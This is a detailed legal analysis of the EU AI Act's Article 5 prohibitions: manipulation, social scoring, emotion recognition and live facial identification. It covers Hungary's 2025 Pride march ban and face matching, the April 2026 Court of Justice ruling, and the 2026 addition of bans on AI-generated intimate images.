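The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, to research before a system reaches the market, or to individuals' purely personal use. Free and open-source software is not exempt from Article 5. The Future of Privacy Forum points out an inconsistency in how the Guidelines treat companies' own systems. The Guidelines count in-house development as putting a system into service, but the Act exempts development before that stage.

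Most of the prohibitions rest on Article 114, the internal market power used for the seal ban. For the rules on police use of live identification, biometric categorisation and individual risk assessment, the legislators also relied on the EU's power over data protection. They probably wanted a second legal basis because police filming a local street involves no cross-border trade. Ireland and Denmark may opt out of the rules that rest on the second basis.

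| Practice | Conditions that must all be met | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Manipulation | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique; appreciably weaker ability to make an informed decision; a decision the person would not otherwise have made; actual or reasonably likely significant harm | Lawful persuasion; lawful medical treatment, normally with explicit consent |
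| (b) Exploiting vulnerability | Exploitation of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation; material distortion of behaviour; actual or reasonably likely significant harm | Other vulnerabilities fall outside |
| (c) Social scoring | Evaluation over time of social behaviour or personal characteristics; worse treatment as a result; treatment in an unrelated context, or unjustified or disproportionate treatment | Lawful evaluation for a specific purpose |
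| (d) Predicting crime | Assessment of an individual's risk of offending; sole reliance on profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime |
| (e) Face scraping | Untargeted scraping by AI; facial images from the internet or CCTV; creation or expansion of a facial recognition database | None |
| (f) Emotion recognition | Inference of emotions; use of biometric data; workplace or education | Medical or safety reasons |
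| (g) Biometric categorisation | Categorisation of individuals; use of biometric data; inference of race, religion or philosophical outlook, political views, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life | Labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired datasets; some categorisation by police |
| (h) Live identification | Real-time identification at a distance; publicly accessible place; law enforcement purpose | Searches for certain victims and missing people; imminent threats to life and terrorist threats; suspects in listed serious crimes |

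### Manipulation and exploitation

Point (a) can apply even if nobody intends the manipulation. The European Commission considers it enough that a system has learned manipulative techniques from its training data, if the other conditions are met. The harm may be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is "significant" depends on its severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts.

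Point (a) prohibits a fitness chatbot that pushes some users to exercise without rest or water, if this creates a realistic danger of a heart attack and the provider has taken no precautions. It does not prohibit a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because they suffer only temporary discomfort. An AI system that merely gets facts wrong is usually outside the ban too, if the provider has warned users and added safeguards.

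The law presumes that the people point (b) protects are less able to defend themselves, so a breach does not require an impaired ability to make an informed decision. A company would breach point (b) by using an algorithm to target desperate people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory loans. Point (b) would not apply if the company chose its audience by telephone model or travel habits, which give some indication of income but do not identify a vulnerable group. Loneliness does not count as a social or economic situation, although a system that exploits lonely people may fall under point (a).

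### Social scores and predictions of crime

The ban on social scoring applies when a score leads to less favourable treatment, such as an extra inspection, that either occurs in an unrelated context or is out of proportion to the behaviour. It does not require proof of harm.

According to the Guidelines, a life insurer would break point (c) if it fed unrelated spending data from a bank into an AI system to set premiums. A motor insurer, however, may charge more to a customer whose in-car device records speeding, if the increase is proportionate to the risk. Ordinary credit scoring is also lawful if it uses relevant financial information and complies with consumer law.

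The ban on crime prediction covers predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality traits. The police may not use AI to predict who will become a terrorist from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status alone. They may use it to support an investigation into a possible armed robbery if the two suspects have discussed buying weapons in online chat groups. Adding a trivial fact to a personality profile does not make the prediction legal, because the European Commission wants any additional element to be "real, substantial and meaningful".

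The ban does not cover predictions about places, such as which districts are likely to have burglaries. But if the police feed a district's score into a profile of someone who lives there, they are making a prediction about an individual. The ban also does not cover predictions of minor administrative offences or predictions about companies.

### Faces, emotions and sensitive traits

The Guidelines' main example of the practice banned by point (e) is a company that collects faces from social networks, converts them into mathematical representations and lets customers search for a match. This closely resembles the American company Clearview AI, which data protection authorities in several member states had fined before the AI Act applied. A company cannot avoid the ban by scraping one group of people at a time until it has collected everyone. But it may search for pictures of one criminal,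 or collect faces to train a system that generates pictures of fictitious people.

The ban on emotion recognition distinguishes expressions from feelings. A broadcaster may count how often its presenters smile at the camera, but it may not use AI to conclude from a missing smile that a presenter is unhappy. Pain and tiredness are physical states, not emotions, so an employer may use software that warns a lorry driver who is getting sleepy.

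Point (g) forbids, for example, software that infers social media users' political views from their photographs so that a campaign can send them tailored messages. Sorting pictures by hair or eye colour is legal because neither is on the list of sensitive characteristics.

Point (h) has the most elaborate exceptions. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* gives two examples of forbidden use: identifying a shoplifter by live facial recognition, and setting up cameras at a busy festival to look for possible criminals. Police can seek permission to look for a particular suspect if the crime is on the Act's list and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

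A national law must allow such searches, and the police must assess the effect on fundamental rights. They also need prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority. In an urgent case they can start without it but must apply within 24 hours, and if the application fails they must stop and delete the data. Critics have accused Hungary of breaking these rules with its 2025 law on Pride marches.

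### Emotion recognition in a call centre

Suppose a call-centre company buys software that analyses calls and labels each speaker as calm, anxious or angry. The company first uses it on its own staff.

A voice is a source of biometric data, so the first two conditions of point (f) are met. The software concludes that the speaker is angry, which is recognising an emotion, whereas only detecting a raised voice would not be. The employees are also at work, so the company is breaking the law unless it has a medical or safety reason, and a wish for friendlier service is neither. Nobody has to prove that an employee suffered or that the software misread anyone. The employees' consent would not make this lawful, because point (f) makes no exception for it.

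The supplier may be in a better position if its software can read emotions in many settings, because it may not know where customers use the software. The European Commission suggests that such a supplier exclude workplace use in its contracts, and expects it to act if it learns that a customer is ignoring the restriction.

The company then switches the software to callers' voices, so that staff know when a customer is losing patience. Point (f) no longer applies, because customers are not the company's workers or students. The software counts as a high-risk system, so the Act requires measures such as risk management and human oversight. The company must also tell callers about the software. The legislators have postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027. Data protection law applies in the meantime, as it did when the company used the software on its staff.

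The company could still break point (a) by manipulating its customers. The Guidelines treat open analysis of customers' emotions to improve service as persuasion. Secretly reading emotions to offer higher prices when people are most likely to accept them counts as manipulation. But point (a) also requires significant harm, and a few extra euros on an electricity bill would probably not qualify.

The company might also try to monitor its staff without breaching point (f). It could transcribe the calls and analyse only the employees' words. Text is not biometric data, so the ban would not apply, even if the company learned much the same about how its staff felt. Or it could grade employees by how angry their customers became. This system appears to fall outside point (f) because it infers only the customers' emotions, though employees might find it just as oppressive. It would probably still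 count as high-risk, because the Act classifies systems that evaluate workers' performance that way.

### How categorical the prohibitions are

*Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the restrictive scope of Article 5 as limited. It rightly distinguishes absolute from relative prohibitions, since most items in the article depend on something besides the technology. Points (a) and (b) depend on harm, and point (c) on whether the treatment is related and proportionate to the behaviour. Point (f) depends on the setting, so the same software is illegal in an office and legal in a shop. Point (h) depends on who is searching, whom they are searching for, and why.

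The prohibition on face scraping comes closest to a flat ban. It applies whether or not the scraping causes harm, and it has no exception for good purposes, so the police may not build a database this way even to solve a murder. But it covers only faces, scraping that involves AI, and databases created or enlarged after the ban took effect in February 2025. A company that stopped scraping before then does not break point (e) by keeping its old database, although data protection law may require it to delete the images.

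The European Commission has also brought back some weighing through interpretation, saying that the chatbot's benefits to smokers' health outweigh their discomfort. The result is defensible without that argument, because temporary discomfort is not significant harm. The European Patent Office refused to hear a similar argument about medical benefits in the WARF stem cell case. The Commission's argument also fits badly with the purpose of protecting people's free choice, because a machine that steers a smoker without her knowledge takes away some of her control, even if she ends up healthier. The Guidelines give a better example, a language course that uses subliminal techniques on people who know about them and have chosen the course.

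### Dignity, privacy and accuracy

The eight prohibitions have different justifications. Dignity is most prominent in points (a) and (b), which the European Commission says should prevent AI from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends". This is close to the French objection to dwarf-tossing, which prevailed even though the performer, Manuel Wackenheim, had consented. In points (a) and (b), however, dignity includes individual autonomy, so a person's informed consent can make a technique lawful.

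The ban on social scoring rests on dignity, equality and the fear of exclusion. The ban on predicting crime reflects the idea, close to the presumption of innocence, that the state should judge people by what they have done. Even very accurate profiling would not remove that objection, since the state would still be treating someone as a suspect because of what other people with similar characteristics did.

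Points (e), (g) and (h) are mainly about privacy. In the recital on face scraping, the legislators refer to a "feeling of mass surveillance". They also feared that live identification would keep people away from demonstrations and that its errors would fall more heavily on some ethnic groups. Point (g) also protects people from discrimination, since employers or officials could misuse a guess about someone's religion or sexual orientation whether or not it was correct.

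Accuracy matters most for the ban on emotion recognition. The legislators had "serious concerns" about the technology's scientific basis, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. A ban based only on these concerns would become harder to defend as the technology improved, much as the exclusion of parthenotes from patents ended once the science was better explained. But the legislators also relied on privacy and the weak position of workers and students. An employee might have more reason to object to software that always detected her anger than to software that often got it wrong.

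### The critics and the drafters' reply

Before the Act was finished, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the proposed rules on manipulation depended on harm to an individual, and so missed harms that build up across society. The final text partly addresses their criticism by including financial harm, mentioning groups in point (a), and no longer requiring intent. But it leaves "significant" harm undefined, and authorities in different countries may set the threshold at different levels until the Court of Justice rules on it.

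Civil rights organisations, including Amnesty International and the network European Digital Rights, focused on the police and regretted that the negotiators had given up the total ban on live facial recognition. The ban does not cover identification from recorded footage, so police can still identify people who attended a demonstration a few days afterwards. Police may also use emotion recognition, and the exclusion for national security leaves states some room to avoid the prohibitions altogether. European companies may sell prohibited systems for use elsewhere in the world.

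The drafters reply that they weighed the interests in live identification themselves. The recitals limit the exceptions to strictly necessary uses whose public importance outweighs the risks. This is a serious answer, because an exception for finding a kidnapped child protects the child's basic rights, and the rules on authorisation limit the intrusion on everyone who walks past the camera. The EU lost the WTO seal case largely because it could not explain its Inuit exception in this way.

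The same test is harder for the ban on emotion recognition to pass. If the reason for the ban is that workers and students cannot easily refuse, it applies at least as strongly to an asylum seeker being questioned by a border guard. Parliament had wanted to protect such people, and the recital on emotion recognition gives no reason why their position is different.

The European Commission answers that a practice outside Article 5 may still be illegal under data protection, consumer or equality law, and that most systems that fall under an exception are high-risk and must meet other requirements. The first point is sound, as the fines against Clearview AI under data protection law show. The second is weaker while the high-risk requirements are not in force. There is also a case for high thresholds, because without a requirement of significant harm, point (a) could expose much irritating but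 trivial advertising to the Act's highest fines.

### How the list changes

Changing the Act's list of prohibitions in Article 5 always takes an ordinary law, whereas the Commission can itself add to the list of high-risk uses, within limits, by a delegated act (a simplified form of legislation). Article 112(1), which RGPD's *Article 112 Evaluation and review* reproduces, requires the Commission to consider once a year whether either list needs amending.

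Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*, reported that the European Commission had missed an August 2025 deadline for the first review. The Commission published its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) on 20 May 2026. The report sets two conditions for prohibiting an AI practice that is not on the current list: the practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights, and other EU laws must leave a gap.

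Most member states that took part in the consultation saw no need for changes yet because they had little experience with the existing rules. One suggested banning AI systems that develop or distribute malware. The Commission thought other laws were probably sufficient but promised to keep monitoring the issue. It also received 547 responses to a public consultation, and slightly more than 10% of them proposed new prohibitions. The Commission counted everyone who left the question unanswered as content with the list, so this figure is weak evidence of how satisfied the others were.

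The Commission's staff also examined 3,791 incidents from a database that the OECD compiles largely from media reports. About a fifth either fell under Article 5 or seemed close enough to warrant further review. From these, the Commission identified one potential gap: AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

The Commission had changed its position on this question. The 2025 Guidelines listed the generation of child abuse material as an example of serious harm under point (b). The 2026 report concluded that neither point (a) nor point (b) covers systems that generate it, because they do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. The later reading fits the text better, since point (b) requires that the system distort the vulnerable person's own behaviour. The change also shows how little companies and victims can rely on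 non-binding guidelines.

Efforts to fill the gap began before the review. Bertuzzi reported in March 2026 that lawmakers and governments were pushing for explicit bans, and the European Parliament and Council added points (ba) and (bb) in July.

Several respondents had asked for a ban on emotion recognition in migration. The European Commission saw no immediate need for one, citing a lack of evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people's rights. But those rules did not yet apply, so nobody could have collected evidence of how well they worked. The Commission marked the subject for further monitoring, along with addictive design, financial scams, and chatbots that offer companionship or mental health support. Its next review is due in 2026.

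The report also dates the enforcement rules from 2 August 2026, a year later than the Future of Privacy Forum does. Under the Act, the enforcement rules on fines and national authorities applied from August 2025, but most of those on market surveillance, which set out how the authorities investigate AI systems, applied from August 2026.

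## Hungary's Pride ban and the first legal tests of Article 5

In March 2025, about six weeks after the AI Act's first prohibitions began to apply, Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and let the police use facial recognition to identify people who marched anyway. The march ban was a traditional moral ban, based on a 2021 law that kept depictions of homosexuality from children. The facial recognition raised a question under point (h) of Article 5, which covers live identification by the police. The EU Court of Justice ruled against the 2021 law in April 2026, but it did not consider the facial recognition because the European Commission had brought the case more than two years before parliament allowed it.

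### The 2021 law on content for minors

Hungary's parliament adopted the law in June 2021, under Prime Minister Viktor Orbán. It began as a bill to increase penalties for sexual abuse of children. Sorbán (2026), in *CJEU*, recounts that last-minute amendments added limits on what minors could see. The central provision, Section 6/A of the child protection law, prohibited giving under-18s access to pornography or to content that "promotes or portrays" homosexuality, gender reassignment or a departure from the identity matching a person's sex at birth. Parliament put similar clauses into the laws on media, advertising and schools.

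The law required bookshops to wrap children's and teenagers' books with LGBTQ characters in plastic or take them off the shelves (Boland, 2026, *Hungary has finally ditched an anti-LGBTQ+ law that's caused controversy for years*). In 2023, the bookshop chain Líra Könyv was fined about €30,000 for selling "Heartstopper", a story about two teenage boys in a relationship, without a wrapper.

The Commission sued Hungary for breaching EU law, with the support of the European Parliament and, by most counts, 16 member states. The Court gave judgment in Commission v Hungary (case C-769/22) on 21 April 2026. It sat as a Full Court of all its judges, which it does only in exceptional cases. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Values of the European Union* (2026), a press release, sets out breaches of four kinds:

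- The law restricted the freedom to provide services, including broadcasting and online services.
- It infringed the Charter rights to non-discrimination, private and family life, freedom of expression and human dignity.
- It breached Article 2 of the EU Treaty, which lists the Union's founding values.
- It breached data protection law by widening access to criminal records without defining precisely enough who could see them and on what conditions.

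The judges accepted part of Hungary's case. EU law does not fully harmonise the protection of minors, so member states have some freedom to decide which content could impair children's "physical, mental or moral development", but they must respect the Charter when they do so. The Hungarian law treated any portrayal of homosexuality as harmful to children, whatever the portrayal's content, and the Court held that this revealed a preference for some identities over others. Under the law, a shop could sell a 14-year-old a love story about a boy and a girl but had to wrap the same story about two boys.

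A state can usually defend a restriction on a Charter right by showing that it is proportionate to a legitimate aim. Hungary could not, because the Court found that its law undermined the essence of the rights concerned, and no aim can justify that, not even the protection of children. The Court added that a state can keep unsuitable programmes away from minors without discriminating in this way.

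### The first findings on dignity and Article 2

*Hungary's anti-LGBTI law and EU values* (De Groot, 2026), a note by the European Parliament's research service, reports that the Court had never before found a breach of the Charter's article on human dignity. It found one here because the law treated a group of people as a threat to society solely for their gender identity or sexual orientation. The law's title also linked them with convicted paedophiles. The judges said this established or reinforced the group's "social 'invisibility'".

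The court relied on dignity to condemn a ban, whereas the authorities in the dwarf-tossing and laser game cases had relied on it to justify one. The finding stays close to the minimum core of dignity that McCrudden identified in the case law, that every human being has a worth others must respect, and it required no disputed theory of what degrades a person. But the same facts also proved discrimination, so the judgment reveals little about when a law would breach only the dignity article.

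The finding on Article 2 was also a first. The article names dignity, freedom, democracy, equality, the rule of law and human rights, but contains no procedure for enforcing them. The treaty's own remedy against a state that abandons these values, under Article 7, is political. The Court held that the values are also legally binding, so the Commission can sue a state for breaching them. The Court limited this power to "manifest and particularly serious breaches" that are incompatible with the Union's identity as a common legal order in a pluralist society. The Hungarian measures met that standard because they formed a coordinated series of discriminatory rules.

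### Why Omega did not help Hungary

In Omega, the Court had let Germany ban a laser game under Germany's own conception of dignity, which other states did not have to share. Hungary made a comparable argument based on national identity. The EU Treaty requires the Union to respect national identities, and Hungary's constitution protects children's "self-identity according to their birth sex" and calls for an education based on Christian culture.

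The Court answered that the treaty protects only a view of national identity consistent with the Union's values. This narrows, but does not remove, the freedom that Omega left to states. Germany had given dignity more protection than EU law required, and its ban covered games of simulated killing, whoever played them. Hungary reduced protection for some people's rights and defined the supposed danger by who those people were.

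A member state can therefore be stricter than its neighbours about what children may watch or read. It could probably bar the sale of novels with explicit sex scenes to under-16s without exceeding its margin of discretion, provided the rule applied equally to gay and straight characters. The test resembles the American objection to morality clauses in trademark law, since in both cases the defect is that the state favours one side of a moral disagreement. The European version is narrower because it concerns discrimination against a protected group and leaves room for other judgments about children's moral development.

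### Criticism of the judgment

Bauer (2026), in *Is Wokism One of the European Fundamental Union's Values?*, makes the conservative case against the ruling. Writing for the European Centre for Law and Justice, a Christian legal advocacy group, he argues that values are usually sources of inspiration or objectives, while principles are legally binding. He says that by enforcing vague values directly, the judges have taken a political power to approve or reject national constitutions. He adds that the separate finding on Article 2 was unnecessary because other provisions were enough to condemn the law.

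Bauer's last point is largely right about Hungary's obligations, because the country would have had to repeal the same clauses if the Court had relied only on the Charter and the services rules. His objection to vagueness is fair, since judges will have to decide what counts as "particularly serious", but the threshold of a manifest and particularly serious breach keeps out ordinary disagreements. He overstates the effect when he writes that states must now allow content that "normalizes" homosexuality among children. States can still restrict a book because of what it depicts, as long as they do not treat homosexuality itself as the harm.

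Lobina and Martínez welcome the judgment but note a tension in how the Court proves a breach of Article 2. The Court treated the number and gravity of other violations as evidence that Hungary had departed from the Union's values, yet it called the breach of Article 2 a separate violation. It is unclear what the Commission would have to show in a future case with no other violation. Martínez directs an organisation that campaigned for member states to join the case, and both authors want the Commission to bring similar cases, for example against Slovakia.

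Regulators cannot use the judgment to extend the AI Act's list of prohibited practices by appealing to the same values. The Court was enforcing a member state's treaty obligations, and companies can still rely on the ruling about the two Greek news portals, under which an offence must be clearly defined.

### The 2025 amendments and how the face matching worked

On 18 March 2025, Hungary's parliament amended the laws on assembly, petty offences (infractions) and facial recognition. *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights*, by Simon, Iwańska and other lawyers and campaigners from four civil rights organisations, reports that parliament passed the amendments within 24 hours and without public consultation. The changes took effect on 15 April.

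The new Section 13/A of the assembly law referred to Section 6/A of the child protection law and required the police to ban any assembly that displays or promotes homosexuality. The official reasoning was that assemblies must respect children's right to proper moral development. The change extended a restriction on what adults could show to children to cover what adults could do in a street where children might see them. Attending a banned march became an infraction, with a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500).

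The third amendment let the police use facial recognition in all infraction cases, even for jaywalking. Simon and colleagues describe the process as follows:

1. The police film an assembly, as they commonly do, and take a still picture of a face from the footage.
2. They send it to a system run by the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences, which converts the face into a biometric template.
3. The system compares the template with a register built from official photographs, including those on identity cards, passports and driving licences.
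4. It returns codes for the five closest matches, and the police decide which of them, if any, is the suspect.

The register covers much of the population, but it does not fall under the AI Act's ban on scraping faces, because the state took the pictures from its own records. The authors inferred part of this account from the legislation. They understood that police could connect to the system directly during a demonstration, but had no confirmation. They filed a freedom of information request and asked the European AI Office, the Commission's AI department, to find out from the Hungarian authorities.

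### Applying point (h) to the marches

Point (h) prohibits the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, apart from listed exceptions. Two of its conditions are easily met. The streets of Budapest are publicly accessible, and the system performs remote biometric identification because it compares people's faces with a register without their involvement. An officer makes the final choice among five candidates, but only after the software has searched the register.

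Whether the identification happens in real time is harder to settle. The Act's definition covers capture, comparison and identification "without a significant delay", and it includes short delays so that the police cannot avoid the ban by waiting briefly. According to the Commission's Guidelines, a delay is significant if the person has probably left the place by the time they are identified.

Suppose an officer films a woman carrying a rainbow flag, sends a still image to the institute and receives five names while she is marching. That is real-time identification, even though the system processed an image and not video. If the officer sends the image from the police station the next morning, point (h) does not apply, although the officer searches the same register and the woman pays the same fine. A Pride march can last for hours, so under the Guidelines' test even an hour's delay might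 count as real time.

The police must also be acting for law enforcement, which in the Act means preventing, investigating or prosecuting criminal offences. Hungary could argue that an infraction is not a crime. Simon and colleagues reply that Hungarian law itself places infractions under the EU's data protection rules for criminal matters. They also cite an earlier Court of Justice ruling (C-439/19), under which the national label is not decisive and a court also looks at the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty. They consider all the criteria met, though severity is the least persuasive, given a fine of €500. Their better argument is that a government could otherwise escape the ban by renaming minor crimes.

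Hungary would gain little by arguing that infractions are not crimes, because the General Data Protection Regulation would then apply to the face matching. That regulation allows the processing of biometric data for identification only on narrow grounds.

None of the exceptions applies. The police would not be looking for a kidnapped or missing person or preventing an attack, and attending a march is not one of the serious crimes on the Act's list. Protecting children's moral development is not among the exceptions either. Even a use within an exception would have needed prior authorisation and an assessment of its effect on fundamental rights, and Simon and colleagues found no such safeguards in the Hungarian law.

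Their conclusion is convincing if the police matched faces during a march. It is less certain that the law broke Article 5 merely by existing, because point (h) forbids a use. Hungary could argue that its courts should read the law as allowing police to match faces only afterwards. But the Act requires any state that wants live identification to regulate it in detail, and a law that connects officers directly to the register without such limits encourages the prohibited use. The Commission can also sue a state over legislation that conflicts with an EU regulation without proving that anyone has applied it.

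### The Commission's response and identification after the event

Within days of the vote, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, called the plan illegal. Zsiros, in *Hungary's Gay Pride surveillance would breach the EU's AI Act*, quotes him as saying that the police may not use biometric cameras on peaceful protesters unless the protesters are linked to serious crimes. Benifei called Hungary "the first big test" of the Act.

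The Commission's spokesperson was more cautious, telling Zsiros that the answer depended on whether the police identified people in real time or afterwards. The Act prohibits real-time identification, with exceptions, and treats later identification as a high-risk use that must meet other requirements. This account is more accurate than Benifei's, which holds only for real-time identification. But it made legality depend on a fact known mainly to the Hungarian police, and the high-risk requirements do not apply until December 2027.

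The Budapest march went ahead on 28 June 2025 despite a police ban. Vatai (2026), in *„Számítunk pár fős ellentüntetésre*, puts attendance at more than 300,000, up from 35,000 in 2024. The AI Act's legislators had feared that live facial recognition would keep people away from demonstrations. The turnout does not prove them wrong. A Pride spokesperson told Vatai that anger at the government brought many people out, and nobody can count those who stayed at home.

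Authorities could not yet enforce the prohibitions with fines at that time, but they could by the next banned march, in Pécs on 4 October. In ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025), three of the four organisations behind the legal analysis called on the Commission to open infringement proceedings and to ask the Court of Justice for interim measures, which would have suspended the Hungarian rules until judgment. ECNL stated as fact that the technology "constitutes real-time remote biometric identification", whereas the legal analysis had presented its account of police practice as an assumption.

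Matching faces afterwards can still be illegal under other laws. The same analysis cites Glukhin v. Russia, in which the European Court of Human Rights found that using facial recognition to identify and arrest a peaceful protester violated his right to private life. In Austria, a regulator applied such limits to police who had stopped and photographed climate protesters in Vienna and later used AI to compare the pictures with a database, according to Kurier's *Gesichtserkennung bei Klimademo war rechtswidrig* (2026).

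*Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*, by epicenter.works, the digital rights group that filed the complaint, reports that the authority ruled the police had acted unlawfully. The comparison, against more than 600,000 faces, had led to a criminal investigation of an innocent person. Point (h) would not have helped the protester, because the police searched the database only later. The protester had to rely on a data protection authority, and data protection law already applied in full.

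Opponents of the face-matching law can draw a further argument of this kind from the April 2026 judgment. The Court faulted Hungary for opening criminal records without saying precisely who could consult them and when, and opponents make a very similar complaint about the face-matching law. This modest finding on data protection may be more useful to them than the historic one on values.

### What the new government has done

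Orbán lost the April 2026 election, and Péter Magyar became prime minister in May. Lobina and Martínez had pointed out that Magyar was vague about LGBTQ rights during the campaign but had reasons to comply with the judgment, including about €700 million in frozen EU funds.

The police did not ban the Budapest march of 27 June 2026, although Section 13/A was still in force. The city's police chief said only that his officers had found no ground for a ban. In *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*, Czene (2026) asked Szabolcs Hegyi, a lawyer at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, to explain the change. Hegyi suspected that the police had followed political wishes in both years. He said they could have given a proper legal reason, which was that the ban had lost its content because Section 13/A depends on the clause that the Court had condemned,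 and EU law takes precedence over national law.

Prosecutors had charged Budapest mayor Gergely Karácsony and the organiser of the Pécs march with holding banned assemblies. They dropped both cases, citing the judgment.

In RTL.hu's *A Pride-törvény módosítását és az azonos neműek házasságát is megvitatná a kormány* (2026), Magyar said that the police could have allowed the 2025 march under the existing rules, and that his government would amend them if professional or civil organisations thought it necessary. His first claim is hard to reconcile with Section 13/A, which Simon and colleagues read as leaving the police no choice. Hungary's supreme court had also upheld the 2025 bans. Hegyi warned that a future government could use the section again as long as it stayed in force.

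Parliament amended the 2021 law on 13 October 2026, by 139 votes to 51. Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026) reports that the new text no longer mentions sexual or gender diversity. It protects under-18s from material that can "seriously impair" their "physical, intellectual, emotional or moral development". Orbán's party, Fidesz, accused the government of "neutering" the law under EU pressure.

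Hungary has replaced a specific moral ban with a general clause. The clause still contains the word "moral", so an official could claim that a novel about two boys in love impairs a child's moral development. The April judgment should prevent that reading, but a bookseller might have to go to court to rely on it.

Neither the Hürriyet Daily News nor Meduza's *Hungary's parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ 'propaganda' restrictions* (2026) reports that parliament also repealed the march ban or the police power to use facial recognition. Meduza writes that human rights advocates welcomed the vote but wanted a review of other discriminatory provisions. The march ban may no longer have any effect if it only refers to the wording that parliament removed. The facial recognition power does not depend on that wording, because it covers every kind of infraction.

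### How Article 5 can reach a court

Governments and EU institutions can ask the Court of Justice to annul a new regulation, but only within about two months of its publication. The AI Act was published in July 2024, so that period ended in the autumn. Private parties would have struggled to get the Act annulled even within that period, as the Inuit organisation did with the seal ban.

The infringement action, which the Commission used against the 2021 law, has no such deadline but can be very slow. The Commission opened its case in July 2021, went to court in December 2022 and won in April 2026. Hungary changed the law six months later, more than five years after adopting it. During that time parliament was able to extend the condemned clause to street marches. A first judgment of this kind normally carries no penalty, and if the state ignores it, the Commission has to sue again to get one.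 The campaigners asked for interim measures over Pécs because a judgment in 2029 would have been of little use to people marching in 2025.

If a national court needs to know what Article 5 means or whether it is valid to decide a case, it can ask the Court of Justice at any time. National judges cannot declare an EU law invalid. Somebody fined for attending a banned march could have argued on appeal that the police had identified them by prohibited means, and the judge could then have asked whether identification after an hour's delay still counts as real-time. The appeal would have depended on the marcher finding out how the police had identified them.

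The first references to invoke the AI Act concern Article 86 rather than Article 5. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with the help of high-risk AI systems. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, identifies two such references, C-806/24 and C-245/25, and expects neither to succeed on that basis yet, partly because of timing. The Court usually takes well over a year to rule on a reference, so one on Article 5 sent in the summer of 2026 would probably not produce a ruling before the second half of 2027.

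Companies are most likely to test Article 5 by appealing a fine. The national court hearing the appeal can refer questions about the prohibition's meaning and validity to the EU Court of Justice. But an authority must first impose a fine, and none had announced any enforcement of Article 5 by February 2026. This route works less well against the police, because the Act lets each member state decide how far its authorities may fine public bodies, so a government can exempt its own police force from fines.

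### A challenge to the Act's legal bases

A company appealing against a fine might argue that the EU had no power to enact the prohibition. Most of Article 5 rests on the internal market power in Article 114, which requires actual or likely obstacles to trade. In the seal case, the legislators could cite bans that some states had passed and others were preparing. They wrote in the AI Act's recitals only that certain member states had "explored" national rules on trustworthy AI. The evidence of diverging laws was thinner for the AI Act, since few states had anything like a ban on emotion recognition at work.

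The challenge would still probably fail. Software crosses borders more easily than sealskin, so diverging national rules would probably have obstructed trade. Judges also tend to assess the main purpose of a law as a whole, and the AI Act as a whole lets compliant systems circulate throughout the Union. The challenge would be strongest against a ban on a use that involves no trade, such as a school monitoring pupils' moods with a program it wrote only for itself, which resembles the posters and ashtrays in the tobacco advertising case. But most schools buy their software, and an exemption for homemade systems would be easy to exploit.

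For point (h), the legislators also relied on Article 16, the EU's power over data protection, so they did not have to depend on Article 114. Article 16 extends to member states only when they carry out activities within the scope of EU law, so a government could object that policing a march in its own capital is a purely domestic matter. However, the EU used the same article in 2016 for its directive on data protection in law enforcement, which also covers police work with no cross-border element. A government would also struggle to invoke the national security exclusion, because it would have to explain how a peaceful Pride march threatened the state.

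## The 2026 ban on AI-generated intimate images

In 2026, the EU's legislators added to Article 5 for the first time. The two new prohibitions concern AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The best-known targets are "nudifiers", apps and websites that turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic nude.

### How the two bans became law

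In *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, Koever (2026) traces the ban on nudifiers to an initiative by members of the European Parliament. The apps had been spreading for years and had become simple enough for children to use. The issue drew the most public attention after users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, generated large numbers of sexualised fakes of people who had not consented, including children, around the start of 2026.

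The legislators already had a bill to which they could attach a ban. The Commission had proposed it in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act and postpone the high-risk requirements. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament passed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* gives most of the dates that followed:

- 13 March 2026: the Council agreed its position.
- 26 March: Parliament adopted its own.
- 7 May: negotiators reached a provisional deal.
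- 16 June: Parliament approved the text.
- 29 June: the Council adopted it.
- 24 July: the EU published it as Regulation 2026/1744, and it entered into force three days later.
- 2 December: the two bans began to apply.

Negotiators had needed almost three years to settle the original list. This time they reached a deal about six weeks after Parliament adopted its position, and 13 days before the Commission's review of Article 5 identified the gap. Outrage over Grok was probably one reason for the speed. Another was that the high-risk requirements would have applied from 2 August if the bill had not passed by then.

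According to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*, 423 members voted for the text, 57 voted against and 174 abstained. Members were voting on the whole package, so these figures do not measure support for the ban. Arba Kokalari, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, presented the package as "pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Some of those who abstained may have wanted the ban without the pause.

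### What points (ba) and (bb) prohibit

The European Parliament and Council adopted a conditional ban on nudification apps, although the other lead negotiator, Michael McNamara, called the result an "outright ban".

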